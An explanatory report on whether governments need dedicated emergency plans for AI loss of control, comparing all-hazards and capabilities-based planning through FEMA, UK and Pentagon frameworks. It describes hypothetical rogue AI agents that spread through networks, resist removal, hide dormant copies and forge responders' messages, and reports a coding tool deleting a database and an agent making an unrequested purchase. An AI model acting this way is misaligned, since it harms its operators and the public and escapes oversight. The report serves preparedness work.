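# All-hazards and capabilities-based planning versus dedicated plans for AI loss of control

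## What is the dispute over planning for a rogue AI?

Emergency planning means deciding in advance who will do what in a disaster. Governments mostly use general frameworks, which assign the tasks common to most disasters, whatever the cause. In the past two years or so, a small group of researchers has asked whether these frameworks would be adequate if an AI system operated outside anyone's control, or whether that event needs a separate plan with its own legal powers and specialists.

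*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise at the research organisation RAND that presented analysts and current and former US officials with a hypothetical crisis. A cyberattack hits US water and power systems, as well as self-driving cars, drones and robots, and 26 people die in Los Angeles. For a week the government cannot establish who did it. Investigators then trace the attack to AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own. No person directs these agents, and their goals are unknown. They have spread through networks around the world and have begun to take over factories.

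An emergency manager would recognise much of the first week's work. Hospitals need fuel for their generators, households need drinking water, and someone has to run a command post, keep the public informed and call in help from neighbouring states. None of this depends on who attacked. The second week brings different tasks. Responders have to find out which machines the AI agents are running on, decide whether to cut off data centres that hospitals and banks also use, and make sure no copies of the agents survive before reconnecting those data centres. Crews normally restore power and networks as fast as they can, but here the same electricity and cables also keep the attacker running.

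### Four terms from emergency planning

All-hazards planning means preparing the functions that most emergencies need, such as command, communication and shelter, whatever the cause. American states and towns take their guidance from the Federal Emergency Management Agency's *Developing and Maintaining Emergency Operations Plans* (2021), which describes a base plan that covers every event and annexes for particular hazards. Its list of annexes includes cyber incidents, power outages and radiological incidents but not AI, though it leaves room for additional hazards.

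In capabilities-based planning, planners start with a budget and choose capabilities that will serve across a wide range of possible situations, instead of buying for the one threat they expect. A capability is the people, equipment, training and authority needed to perform a stated task to a stated standard. An example would be a team that can restore a water plant's control system within two days, whoever or whatever broke it.

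A scenario is a description of events that planners use to test a response or decide how large it should be. In a point scenario, planners fix every detail of a single case and build their response to it, but the real event may turn out differently.

A dedicated plan is written specifically for AI loss of control, with its own triggers, authorities and responders. It may stand alone or form an annex to a general plan, and supporters of a dedicated plan can disagree about which form is better.

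### What counts as loss of control

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines loss of control as one or more general-purpose AI systems operating outside anyone's control, when regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. General-purpose systems are those that can perform a wide variety of tasks. The definition carries weight because over 100 experts contributed to the report, with advisers nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations. It is also strict. A chatbot that threatens a user is behaving as nobody intended, but this doesn't count as loss of control because its operator can still switch it off.

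A rogue AI is a system that acts against its operators' instructions and resists or evades correction. This is the adversarial form of loss of control. People could also lose control if many systems interacted faster than anyone could supervise them, or if a society became so dependent on AI that it could no longer do without it. Bengio and colleagues set aside this last, passive form and focus on systems that undermine oversight.

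Experts disagree widely about how likely loss of control is. Some consider even human extinction plausible. Others think that AI systems will never acquire the necessary abilities, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues judged that AI systems at the time showed early signs of these abilities, but not at a level that would enable loss of control. They added that managing the risk could require substantial advance preparation.

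Other definitions differ in ways that matter to planners. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) uses the test of "no clear path to regaining control". This wording leaves doubt about whether control counts as lost when recovery is possible but ruinously expensive. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, had raised the same doubt about the earlier edition of the international report, which used the same phrase. The report's 2026 edition counts such cases as loss of control, and a government can plan for them.

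Read literally, the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI models sets a much lower bar for loss of control, because it refers to humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Stix and colleagues observe that this has already happened, when an AI coding tool wiped a production database even though its users had explicitly told it to change nothing. They doubt that the code's drafters had such cases in mind, and they propose three degrees of loss of control to separate them from more serious ones.

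- A **deviation** causes some harm or inconvenience, and people can contain it easily. The wiped database belongs here. So does a purchase that OpenAI's agent Operator made without asking, after the user had told it only to find the cheapest option.
- **Bounded loss of control** causes great damage. Containment is difficult and may be very expensive, but it remains possible. In one scenario of this degree an AI system locks administrators out of critical infrastructure, hospitals and ports slow to a crawl, and people eventually take the systems offline while the AI resists removal.
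- **Strict loss of control** is permanent and as severe as an event can be. The main example is human extinction.

Stix and colleagues derived the degrees from a review of 130 works. They found 40 scenarios that fitted at least one of four published definitions of loss of control, and kept the 12 that were concrete enough for an estimate of economic damage. They then rated each for severity (how many people suffer and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm), using economic damage as a proxy for both. A scenario that costs *D* dollars scores 100 × log₁₀(*D*) / log₁₀(5.5 × 10¹⁴), so a loss of one dollar scores 0 and a loss of $550 trillion scores 100. They classed eight of the 12 scenarios as bounded and four as strict.

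Stix and colleagues based the boundary between a deviation and bounded loss of control on an existing government threshold. *The Strategic National Risk Assessment in Support of PPD 8* (Department of Homeland Security, 2011) lists events that could test the preparedness of the whole United States and sets a minimum level of harm for many of them. An earthquake, flood, hurricane or wildfire qualifies if direct economic losses exceed $100 million. A cyberattack on physical infrastructure qualifies at one death or $100 million in losses, and a cyberattack on data qualifies at $1 billion. Stix and colleagues took the $1 billion, the highest of these figures, and adjusted it for inflation to about $1.4 billion, which is 62 on their scale. Their upper boundary is existential catastrophe, the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, but they could not find a figure for it in the literature.

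Linking the lower boundary to an official threshold gives it a meaning that emergency managers already know, but the link is loose. The cheapest of the 12 scenarios costs $30 billion, so any line below that would have sorted them the same way. Choosing the data threshold has odder results, because Stix and colleagues count only dollars, whereas Homeland Security counted deaths and dollars separately and refused to convert one into the other. If an AI system attacked a power grid, killed 26 people and caused half a billion dollars of damage, it would be a national-level event under the government's rule for physical infrastructure but a deviation under Apollo's boundary. Stix and colleagues also use the same dollar estimate for persistence as for severity, so in practice the second scale adds no information. They offer their boundaries as aids to intuition, not exact lines, and the three degrees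 are useful without the numbers.

The degree of lost control determines whether there is anything to plan. A firm whose coding agent deletes a database can restore a backup without government involvement. At the other extreme, Gruetzemacher (2026) concludes in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* that scenarios in which nobody can regain control call for no response plan. They call instead for earlier work to make control recoverable, such as fitting energy supplies with physical shutdown switches that only humans can operate. The dispute over emergency plans therefore concerns the cases in between, where people can regain control but only with very large losses.

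Responders may not know at the time which degree of loss of control they are facing. Stix and colleagues warn that it can be hard to say when control was lost, and that a small, contained deviation may be an early sign of something worse. The same uncertainty came up in RAND's *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*, which left open when AI-enabled cyberattacks stop being a routine operational problem and become a national crisis. Planners therefore have to choose a trigger that works before anyone knows how serious the incident is.

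### Three positions

One possible view is that general emergency plans are enough. On this view, people suffer in any disaster mainly because they lose power, water, communications or medical care, so money spent on restoring those helps in every emergency. A plan for an event that may never happen takes staff and funds away from floods and epidemics, which are certain to happen. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) gives this view some support. It finds only weak plausibility for loss-of-control scenarios and stresses that oversight bodies must divide limited resources among several risks. But it also recommends continued monitoring and research into loss of control, which falls well short of arguing that general plans are enough.

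The best argument for a separate plan is that a rogue AI would adapt to the response and would run on the same infrastructure everyone else uses. Gruetzemacher calls managing such incidents a distinct policy domain that requires dedicated planning. In his account, responders contain the AI by denying it data centres, networks and power. They might then have to shut down infrastructure that they would restore under other plans, and they could hardly improvise the legal authority to do this or the food and medicine people would need during the shutdown. The players in RAND's exercise also wanted a detailed plan before the crisis, but they wanted one regardless of who had caused the attack. Their preference therefore supports a good general plan for cyberattacks about as much as it supports a separate plan for AI.

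A middle option is to keep the general plan and add an annex covering only what this hazard requires beyond it. Governments already handle other unusual dangers this way. The Department of Homeland Security said the wide range of threats in its assessment confirmed that preparedness should be all-hazards and capability-based, but it also noted that nuclear attacks and chemical releases require additional specialised response. With an annex, the state doesn't need a second command structure, and the people who would use it already know the base plan. The drawback is that an annex keeps the base plan's assumptions. FEMA, for instance, expects most operations to start locally and draw in outside help as the affected area needs it, but AI agents that have spread across the world's networks have no affected area in that sense.

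Supporters of an annex and supporters of a separate plan both want someone to decide in advance on triggers, powers and specialists. They disagree about whether the base plan would help or hinder the response to a loss of control.

### The damage and its source

Arguments about all three positions often conflate two questions. The first is whether a government can deal with the damage by caring for the injured, keeping order and restoring services. The second is whether anyone can stop the source of the damage, in this case by preventing the AI system from acting further. A hurricane raises only the first question, because nobody can stop it and it passes by itself. A chlorine leak raises both, and the fire service sends one crew to close the valve while another clears the street. A rogue AI resembles the leak, except that the AI may work against the people trying to shut it off.

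Stix and colleagues come close to this distinction in their account of persistence, which covers both how hard it is to prevent the AI system from taking further harmful actions and how hard it is to interrupt the harmful process it has already begun. Stopping the system may not stop the harm. If an AI system brought about the release of an engineered virus, technicians might shut the system down within an hour, but the epidemic would go on for months, and health agencies would fight it much as they fight other epidemics. Conversely, crews may restore a city's water supply while the AI agents that cut it off are still running and able to do it again.

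For this reason, Gruetzemacher puts the work in a fixed order. Responders first contain the system, which takes away its freedom to act even if the system itself survives. They must then neutralise the threat before relaxing containment, because the system may have left dormant copies on other devices and could restart from them. Recovery comes last, whereas in an ordinary blackout it starts at once. A mayor following a sound blackout plan could therefore want the power back on while an engineer following a sound plan for a rogue AI wants it kept off.

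General plans are strongest at handling the damage from an attack by a rogue AI, while most of the case for more specific plans concerns stopping the attack at its source. A country could have excellent shelters, full fuel depots and a well-drilled command post, and still have nobody with both the authority and the skill to disconnect the data centre the attack is coming from.

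## How does all-hazards emergency management work?

Different hazards often require the same tasks, so all-hazards planners assign those tasks once, in a base plan, instead of writing a new plan for every hazard. In FEMA's example, a flood, a wildfire and a chemical spill arrive at different speeds and affect areas of different sizes, but any of them can force a county to order an evacuation and open shelters.

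Evacuation and shelter deal with the damage from a hazard but don't stop its source. In the American system, different bodies are responsible for stopping different sources, and it isn't obvious which would be responsible for a rogue AI.

### Base plan, annexes and command

A county's emergency operations plan opens with the base plan. In it, planners describe the community and its risks, state their assumptions, name the officials in charge and the laws they act under, and set out how agencies will share information and pay for supplies. The plan also has hazard-specific annexes and functional annexes. Each functional annex details a single job, such as sheltering people or keeping radio networks running, for any emergency that requires it.

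The 2021 edition of FEMA's guide spends about twenty pages on functional annexes and about six on hazard-specific annexes, so FEMA evidently expects most of the detail to be shared across hazards. The guide sorts hazards into natural, technological (such as power cuts and radiological incidents) and human-caused (such as cyber incidents and terrorism). A rogue AI could count as either technological or human-caused, since people built the system but nobody ordered the attack.

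FEMA lets all-hazards planners start from the functions a county must perform, the capabilities it has, or a scenario whose effects they work through. Most combine these methods, and they use scenarios mainly to write the hazard-specific annexes. FEMA also tells planners to write down any exceptional policy a hazard may require and the trigger for using it. Its examples are mild, such as waiving transport rules or redirecting resources. Deliberately cutting power to a data centre would be far more drastic, but the same format could include it.

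Once an emergency begins, responders organise under the Incident Command System, which California's fire services developed after the wildfires of 1970. One incident commander, or a small group drawn from several agencies, sets the objectives. An operations section carries out the response, a planning section gathers information and prepares the next shift's plan, a logistics section finds people and equipment, and a finance section keeps the accounts. Each supervisor directs only about five people, so a command can grow from one fire crew to several thousand responders without changing its structure. Away from the scene, emergency operations centres find resources, and groups of senior officials set priorities when several incidents need the same resources.

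Incident command is part of the National Incident Management System, a wider set of rules that FEMA intends for all incidents "regardless of cause, size, location or complexity". The rules include standard job titles and qualifications, so a county that borrows a logistics chief from another state knows what that person can do.

The federal government follows the same pattern on a larger scale. The White House's *Presidential Policy Directive/PPD-8* (2011) ordered a national preparedness goal and a planning framework for each of five mission areas. It called for frameworks built around all-hazards basic plans, with annexes for requirements unique to particular threats. An interagency operational plan supports each framework with more detail on tasks, staff and supplies. Federal departments write their own plans under these where needed.

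The resulting *National Preparedness Goal* (2015) divides the work into core capabilities. FEMA's *Mission Areas and Core Capabilities* lists 32. Planning, public information and operational coordination belong to all five mission areas, while most of the others belong to one or two.

| Mission area | Aim | Some of its capabilities | Use in a long power cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevention | Stop a threatened or actual act of terrorism | Forensics and attribution; interdiction and disruption | None, unless terrorists caused it |
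| Protection | Safeguard people, systems and networks against attacks and disasters | Cybersecurity; physical protective measures | Guarding substations and control systems |
| Mitigation | Lessen the harm from future disasters | Long-term vulnerability reduction | Burying cables and fitting backup generators in advance |
| Response | Save lives and meet basic needs after an incident | Mass care; logistics; infrastructure systems | Delivering fuel and water, opening shelters |
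| Recovery | Restore infrastructure, housing and the economy | Economic recovery; infrastructure systems | Rebuilding the grid and reopening businesses |

Federal planners imagined a cascading disaster to work out what response and recovery would require. The scenario drew on a large earthquake, a major hurricane and an attack with a weapon of mass destruction. These hazards would stretch hospitals and supply lines about as far as anything could, but none of them involves an attacker that watches the repair crews and changes its behaviour in response.

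### Three weeks without power

Suppose an ice storm brings down transmission lines in January and several states lose electricity for three weeks. The utility's crews and the local fire and ambulance services respond first. The county opens its emergency operations centre under the base plan and uses its functional annexes to set up heated shelters and warn residents about carbon monoxide. Its power outage annex should already list the hospitals, water plants and nursing homes that need generators soonest. FEMA's *Planning Guides* offers separate guidance on power outages to utilities and healthcare facilities as well as governments, partly so that they can agree on these priorities beforehand.

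Within days the county runs short of fuel and staff. The state sends its own teams and perhaps the National Guard, and the governor can borrow more from other states under a standing mutual aid compact. The county should also have a plan for getting supplies to survivors, because since 2019 FEMA has required every recipient of its emergency management performance grants to have one as an annex.

If the state expects to run out as well, the governor asks the President for an emergency or major disaster declaration under the Stafford Act, the main federal law on disaster aid. Federal agencies then supply help through 15 Emergency Support Functions, which group assistance by type, such as energy, communications or mass care. They also have an annex for this specific event, the Power Outage Incident Annex of 2017, which covers the knock-on effects of a long outage. Officials at every level first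 try to stabilise what FEMA calls community lifelines, the services that let everything else in a community function.

The system suits this event well. Most of the tasks are common to other disasters, each level of government knows when to call on the next, and the annexes add knowledge about electricity without creating a second chain of command. The ice also melts on its own, and crews can restore each line as soon as they reach it because restoring power can't make the storm worse.

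### Prevention covers only terrorism

If terrorists had caused the same power cut by breaking into the grid's control systems, and could do it again, another part of the government would join in. The White House defined prevention in 2011 as the capabilities needed "to avoid, prevent, or stop a threatened or actual act of terrorism", so this mission area includes stopping an attack that has already begun. According to the *National Preparedness Goal*, the other four mission areas are all-hazards by design, whereas prevention deals specifically with imminent terrorist threats, against which the government may use all instruments of national power.

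On a plain reading, stopping a rogue AI falls outside this mission area, because an AI system acting on nobody's behalf is not a terrorist. President Bush had already tied prevention to terrorist attacks in the 2003 directive that PPD-8 replaced in 2011. The *National Prevention Framework* (2015) kept the focus on thwarting an initial or follow-on terrorist attack.

Congress had used broader language. Under the Post-Katrina Act of 2006, which the Congressional Research Service quotes in *National Preparedness Policy*, the preparedness system should help the nation prevent natural disasters, terrorism "and other man-made disasters". A president could therefore widen the definition with a new directive and stay within the purpose Congress set.

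PPD-8 organises preparation and does not bar the government from stopping a rogue AI today. Obama stated in it that nothing in the directive should alter or impede the legal authorities of federal departments. The protection mission area already covers man-made disasters and cybersecurity. It shares with prevention a capability called interdiction and disruption, which means delaying, intercepting or halting threats and hazards in general. An official could prepare for a rogue AI under that capability.

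However, responders may lack the skills for an AI incident even when the name of an existing capability seems to cover it. The prevention targets for interdiction and disruption concern vehicles, cargo, people, money and dangerous materials such as explosives. Forensics and attribution includes analysis of digital media and networks, but it appears only under prevention, where its purpose is to trace terrorist acts to their source. Much of that expertise would be useful against a rogue AI, but nobody has had to train for a case in which the source is a piece of software.

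The gap might also matter less in the first days of a crisis. In RAND's exercise, the government spent a week unable to say who was behind the attacks, and officials facing dead civilians and failing power stations would surely treat terrorism as a possibility. Counterterrorism teams would probably be at work long before anyone suspected an AI system. But when investigators ruled out a human attacker, the reason for those teams' involvement would weaken just as the technical problem became clear. Revising the definition would remedy that, and would cost less than finding and training people who can do the work.

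### The case for generic planning

Much of the argument for all-hazards planning comes from the sociologist E. L. Quarantelli, who co-founded the Disaster Research Center at Ohio State University in 1963 and spent decades studying how people and organisations behave in disasters. He used "agent" to mean the physical cause of a disaster, such as a tornado or a toxic gas, not an AI agent.

Quarantelli and his colleagues distinguished agent-generated demands, which come from the hazard, from response-generated demands, which come from the effort to deal with it. A flood creates a need for sandbags, and an earthquake creates a need to dig people out of rubble. Both require dozens of organisations that seldom work together to communicate, keep reassessing the situation, mobilise people and equipment, coordinate, and settle who has authority over whom. These response-generated demands recur across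 disasters because they arise from cooperation under pressure and depend little on the hazard.

Quarantelli argued in *The Case for a Generic Rather Than Agent Specific Approach to Disasters* (1992) that planning should be based on what disasters have in common. People respond to warnings in much the same way whether the danger is a hurricane or a chemical cloud. The differences that matter, such as the amount of warning, do not follow the usual hazard categories, so a sudden flood may have more in common with an explosion than with a slow flood. Generic planning also saves money and avoids the overlaps and gaps that appear when separate offices plan for separate hazards.

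His distinction separates two claims in the all-hazards case, one stronger than the other. The claim about response-generated demands should hold even for a hazard nobody has seen before, because any large response involves many organisations. FEMA's evacuation example supports the weaker claim, that different hazards create some of the same demands. Floods, fires and chemical spills all create a need to move people out of danger, but a new hazard may not, so planners have to check task by task which demands it shares.

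All-hazards planning suits wildfires well. Specialised crews fight the fire, but the evacuation routes, shelters, public warnings and command post could also serve in a flood with few changes. Residents can usually see or smell the danger, and the standard advice to leave early is right.

Radiation is harder to handle with a general plan. Responders cannot see it, so they need instruments to know where they may go and records of the dose each of them has received. Specialists have to forecast where the wind will carry it, and others must decontaminate people before they enter a shelter. The standard advice to evacuate may even be wrong, because staying indoors can be safer than driving through a radioactive plume. A base plan without a radiological annex could therefore send people into danger even if everyone followed it correctly. FEMA acknowledges that some jurisdictions must follow separate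 federal requirements when they plan for radiological emergencies.

People sheltering from radiation still need food, and the agencies helping them still need a commander and a shared radio channel. The radiation hazard is a reason not to rely on the base plan alone, but it is little reason to write a wholly separate plan. The nuclear annex is therefore an attractive model for AI loss of control.

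Unlike radioactive dust, a rogue AI might react to being monitored, and it might read or forge responders' messages, which would make communication and coordination harder. Responders would still have to perform all of Quarantelli's generic tasks, but they might need unusual means of doing so, such as radios and paper records that the AI could not reach. An annex for AI would therefore have to amend the common parts of the plan as well as add specialists.

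### Lead departments in Britain

Britain also combines a general framework with specific plans, but assigns responsibility differently. *The Amber Book* (2025) describes the UK government's crisis framework as "risk-agnostic". It applies to emergencies at home or abroad, malicious or accidental, sudden or slow. It also informs plans for particular risks, and one of its principles is that organisations should have both specific and generic plans.

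Local services handle most emergencies by themselves. When an emergency is too large for them, a lead government department takes charge, normally the one that already makes policy on the subject. The most serious crises go to COBR, the Cabinet Office arrangement through which ministers coordinate the whole government's response. One of the guiding thresholds for using COBR is that the event is rare or unique and differs substantially from existing planning assumptions, as a rogue AI attack would.

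*The Roles of Lead Government Departments, Devolved Administrations and Other Public Bodies* (2023) lists the UK government department that leads on each kind of emergency. In a long power cut in Great Britain, the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero leads from the first risk assessment to recovery. In a radiation emergency, the lead depends on the source, so ministers have to know something about the source before they know who is in charge. The same department leads the response to an accident at a civil nuclear site, but the Ministry of Defence leads if the site is military, and the Home Office generally leads if someone released the material on purpose. After a civil accident, the environment department handles the clean-up in England.

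When critical services are disrupted, including by cyberattack or major software failure, the British list assigns a lead department according to the service affected. If a rogue AI attacked power, water and transport in England at once, each would have its own lead department, and COBR would coordinate them. This arrangement covers the damage well, but none of the list's 44 entries, from infectious diseases to disruption of the emergency services, covers an AI system as the source.

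When it is unclear which department should lead, the framework has the Cabinet Office advise the Prime Minister's Office on the choice and coordinate the response in the meantime. This would prevent the response from stalling on the first day, but it does little for preparation in the years before, because the lead department is also the body that assesses the risk, writes the plan and runs the exercises. For what the government calls whole-of-system crises, whose effects cascade through society for a long time, the Cabinet Office shares the planning with the department that owns the risk. If no department has taken ownership, the Cabinet Office has no department to plan with.

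The UK government says that a national response will always prioritise certain objectives, which it calls invariant. They include protecting life, continuing normal activity and restoring disrupted services. If services had been shut off to contain a rogue AI, an official who followed these objectives would lean towards reconnecting them unless a specific plan gave a reason to wait. Responders could still justify keeping services off as protecting life, and the government says that it will adapt its arrangements to each crisis and that officials should fall back on common sense.

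The British framework recognises rolling crises, in which the situation stabilises and then worsens again, sometimes because nobody has dealt with the root cause. The UK government gives a series of strikes as an example. If an AI system survived on forgotten servers after engineers had restored the grid, the crisis would follow the same pattern, and COBR could resume its work without new rules.

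### The American review of all-hazards planning

In March 2025, *Executive Order 14239* (Trump, 2025) gave the US national security adviser 180 days to review critical infrastructure policies and recommend how to shift "from an all-hazards approach to a risk-informed approach". A parallel review of preparedness and response policies, including PPD-8, was due after 240 days and would also recommend moving away from all-hazards planning. The order also called for a National Risk Register to quantify "natural and malign risks" to infrastructure and inform federal budgets.

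The order does not define "risk-informed", and risk-informed planning differs less from all-hazards planning than it sounds. FEMA's guide already called for plans that were both. Under that guide, planners work out which hazards matter most, then write down the common tasks once. Trump may have meant only that spending should go to the largest risks, in which case base plans could stay as they are. Or he may have meant that governments should drop the common base and plan for a chosen set of hazards, which would be a much bigger change.

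Either version could help or harm preparation for AI loss of control. Officials who ranked it among the leading risks might write a plan for it sooner. But a register that depends on numbers favours hazards with a long record, such as floods, and a base plan covers events that nobody thought to rank. The phrase "natural and malign" raises a doubt similar to the one about prevention, because an AI system that escapes control through a design error is not natural, and its makers meant no harm.

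Trump's order revoked none of the policies on its list. NACo, which represents American counties, told them in *White House signs executive order examining state and local preparedness* that the order would produce recommendations and did not shift costs or responsibilities to them. The preparedness review was supposed to draw on the findings of a council that Trump had appointed to reform FEMA, but the council was late. According to unnamed sources in The Independent's *Trump administration makes major changes to a report it commissioned*, the council's draft was more than 160 pages long in early November 2025, and the homeland security secretary's office then cut it to about 20. The sources said council members feared losing recommendations on preparedness.

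The FEMA Review Council approved its final report in May 2026, nearly six months after the deadline for the review it was meant to inform. CBS News reported in *Trump-appointed FEMA Review Council proposes major redesign of federal disaster response role* that the council wanted to replace FEMA with a leaner agency, which stopped short of the administration's earlier vows to dismantle it. States would receive payments within 30 days of a disaster instead of waiting for reimbursement, but they would qualify for help less often. According to WSKG's *A Trump council recommends overhauling FEMA. Here are 3 key changes* (2026), the council proposed raising the damage threshold for federal aid by more than 50%, and it calculated that 29% of the disasters declared between 2012 and 2025 would not have met the adjusted threshold. Many of the changes would require action by Congress.

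These proposals concern who pays for disasters and who runs the recovery. They would leave a county's base plan and annexes much as they were, with less federal money to support them. In August 2026, Cameron Hamilton became FEMA's first permanent administrator of Trump's second term. Frank (2026), in *FEMA overhaul now likely as agency gets new leader backed by Congress*, expected the appointment to bring changes to disaster aid. A month later, Brown (2026), in *FEMA’s future looks clearer. Disaster aid is still uncertain*, wrote that the agency was rebuilding after a year of upheaval and that states did not know what support they could count on.

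For a state facing three weeks without power, that uncertainty is more serious than the dispute over the term "all-hazards". American plans start locally on the assumption that outside help will follow. If it may not, the case that general plans are enough is somewhat weaker for every hazard, including AI. A separate AI plan would have the same weakness, because people without power during a shutdown would depend on the same fuel, shelters and federal money.

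## Does capabilities-based planning remove the need for scenarios?

An all-hazards plan sets out who runs a county's shelters, but not how many generators to buy or which specialists to train. Capabilities-based planning is a way to make those choices without knowing which emergency will come. Despite the name, planners in both defence and homeland security have used scenarios to work out which capabilities they need. Their choice of scenarios affects what they buy, so they may still need one for AI loss of control.

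### Davis's method

*Analytic Architecture for Capabilities-Based Planning, Mission-System Analysis, and Transformation*, by the RAND analyst Paul Davis (2002), set out how the US Defense Department could put the approach into practice. Davis defined capabilities-based planning as planning under uncertainty to build capabilities that will be useful against many different challenges, within a budget that forces choices. He put uncertainty first because he thought it was fundamental and that planners should stop treating it as a nuisance. He included the budget to rule out preparing for everything that might conceivably happen.

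He criticized planning around point scenarios, in which every detail of the war is specified. From the 1960s, the Pentagon sized its forces for one or two such wars against the most demanding enemies. This worked reasonably well while the main enemy was the Soviet Union, which posed threats on land, at sea, in the air and in space. In the 1990s, planners switched to an Iraqi attack on Kuwait and Saudi Arabia and a North Korean invasion of South Korea. They assumed larger enemy armies than either country was likely to have, and believed this made the scenarios a safe upper limit.

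Davis objected that a scenario can be difficult in one respect and easy in another. A huge army takes time to assemble, so the defenders get some warning, and a war in a familiar place may start with well-stocked bases nearby. A smaller surprise attack could be harder to stop.

In Davis's method, planners start with a long list of possible conflicts, each described by little more than a name. His had 15, from a Chinese attack on Taiwan to American attacks on Latin American drug lords. For each important entry, planners then vary the assumptions about how the war began, who is allied with whom, what each side wants, how large the forces are and how well they fight, the terrain and weather, and technical details such as how fast an army can move. They test each option across all these cases and look for the conditions in which it fails. Finally, they compare what each possible purchase would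 add for its cost and choose a portfolio.

One of his examples is about stopping an invading army within 100 kilometres, using only air and missile strikes. The result depends on how fast the army advances, how many armoured vehicles the defenders must destroy, how long enemy air defences keep aircraft away, how many aircraft and missile launchers are ready on the first day, and how many vehicles each can destroy per day. Two values for each of these five variables give 32 cases. The defenders succeed only in favourable combinations, such as when the army advances slowly and they overcome its air defences within a day. With a single scenario, planners could easily have missed that what the United States could do in the first few days, with little warning, often mattered more than the total size of its forces.

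Choosing a portfolio takes judgement as well as analysis. Davis suggested scoring each purchase against several goals, giving each goal a weight and comparing the total with the cost. Since nobody can prove that a set of weights is correct, he recommended repeating the exercise with weights that people with different views would choose. A purchase is a safe choice if it ranks high every time. In his example, which used invented figures, a $50 million package of small bombs and a $250 million joint headquarters both ranked above another squadron of F-22 fighters at $600 million.

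### A small example

Suppose an American state has $10 million to prepare for long power cuts. Its officials consider three scenarios: an ice storm that also brings down the phone network, criminals breaking into the grid's control systems, and AI agents attacking the same systems and returning after every repair. The officials could buy four capabilities, whose prices are invented for this example.

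| Candidate capability | Cost | Ice storm | Criminal cyberattack | Rogue AI attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generators and fuel | $5 million | Needed | Needed | Needed |
| Team to repair grid controls | $3 million | Not needed | Needed | Needed |
| Backup radio network | $2 million | Needed | Not needed | Not needed |
| Team to find and isolate AI systems | $2 million | Not needed | Not needed | Needed |

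This example assumes, for simplicity, that the state copes with a case only if it has everything that case requires. All four capabilities would cost $12 million, which is too much. Generators, the repair team and radios cost exactly $10 million and cover the ice storm and the criminals. Replacing the radios with the AI team would cost the same and cover both cyberattacks, but not the ice storm. Most officials would probably keep the radios, because ice storms are common.

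Including the rogue AI scenario was still worthwhile, because the officials now know that covering it would cost another $2 million. If they had considered only the ice storm and the criminals, the AI team would have been useless in both scenarios, so nobody would have had a reason to propose it.

The officials should also vary the details of each case. If the storm leaves the phone network working, they can do without the radios, and $10 million covers all three cases. If the AI agents have broken into the phone network, the state needs the radios for that case too, and no $10 million portfolio is enough for it. A changed assumption can therefore matter as much as an additional scenario. Davis likewise found that in war planning the name of a scenario often mattered much less than its details.

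### The Pentagon debate

Donald Rumsfeld, then defense secretary, adopted capabilities-based planning in the 2001 Quadrennial Defense Review, the Pentagon's periodic review of strategy. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Threats or Capabilities?* (2009), planners began to focus on how an enemy might fight instead of who it might be. They considered what adversaries might acquire, such as anti-satellite weapons and cyberwar systems, and worked out what American forces would need in response.

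Critics said that capabilities-based planning hid choices and left priorities vague. If a general asks for aircraft to defend South Korea, others can ask how many that would take and whether the danger is real. It is harder to question a request for a broad ability to strike distant targets. *Bad Idea*, published in 2017 by CSIS, a Washington think tank, lists several such complaints. One critic wrote that capabilities-based planning had pre-empted strategy, and another that it helped to justify big, expensive weapons programmes. A third wanted to return to named threats because they provided clear benchmarks.

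The wars in Iraq and Afghanistan made these complaints more pressing. Supporters of the ground forces argued that the Pentagon was neglecting soldiers in actual wars while buying advanced systems for possible future ones. General James Mattis suggested that the Pentagon might also have lost public support by moving away from named threats. Under Rumsfeld's successor, Robert Gates, planners relied heavily on scenarios about specific countries. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported in 2009 that the Pentagon was now unlikely to pay for a weapon unless someone could match it to a present or near-present danger. The magazine favored combining the two approaches, because planners who focused on a few named enemies had failed to foresee the Gulf War, Kosovo and the September 11 attacks.

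Defenders of capabilities-based planning replied that it had always used threats. Davis had already called the contrast with threat-based planning a red herring in 2002. He wanted planners to consider many specific threats, because serious planning needs concrete cases and people think more creatively about a danger they find credible. The National Research Council's *Naval Analytical Capabilities* (2005) adopted his definition, noting that the government had no official one. The council agreed that older planning was obviously right to consider threats but had gone wrong by relying on point scenarios. It called for several fundamentally different scenarios, with many cases in each. CSIS concluded that the two approaches differed only in the range of threats they covered, and it blamed much of the confusion on the 2001 review's poor description of capabilities-based planning.

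This reply holds for Davis's method but not for everything the Pentagon did in its name. An agency can talk about capabilities without testing them across many cases or admitting which risks it has decided to accept. *The U.S. Department of Defense's Planning Process* (Mazarr, Best and colleagues, 2019) found that the Pentagon's process still produced useful insight but adapted slowly and tended to settle on single approved solutions. It also found that any workable approach has to consider both threats and capabilities.

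One of Davis's historical examples supports that conclusion. In 1979, he was lead author of a Pentagon study of possible crises in the Persian Gulf, where the United States had almost no forces and would have needed months to send more than a token number. The study led the United States to stock ships with military equipment and create a task force that later became US Central Command. The planners used scenarios only as illustrations, starting with an Iraqi invasion of Kuwait and switching to the defence of Iran after the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan. When Iraq did invade Kuwait in 1990, the same capabilities were available.

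Davis rightly presents this as a success for planning that was not tied to one scenario. But the planners had also looked at the right region, and their original illustrative scenario closely resembled the war that followed. If the Gulf had been missing from their list, they might not have noticed that they couldn't get there in time.

### Fifteen scenarios and 36 capabilities

In December 2003, President Bush ordered the Department of Homeland Security to set measurable targets for national preparedness, and the department then took up capabilities-based planning. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed the work in *Homeland Security* (2005).

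The department started from 15 National Planning Scenarios written by the White House's Homeland Security Council. Twelve were terrorist attacks, including a nuclear explosion, the release of anthrax, the deliberate spread of foot-and-mouth disease and a cyberattack. The other three were a major earthquake, a major hurricane and an influenza pandemic. Officials listed the tasks each scenario would require and removed duplicates, which left more than 1,600. Working with state and local responders, they picked out about 300 critical tasks and grouped them into 36 capabilities. These formed the Target Capabilities List, an earlier counterpart of today's 32 core capabilities.

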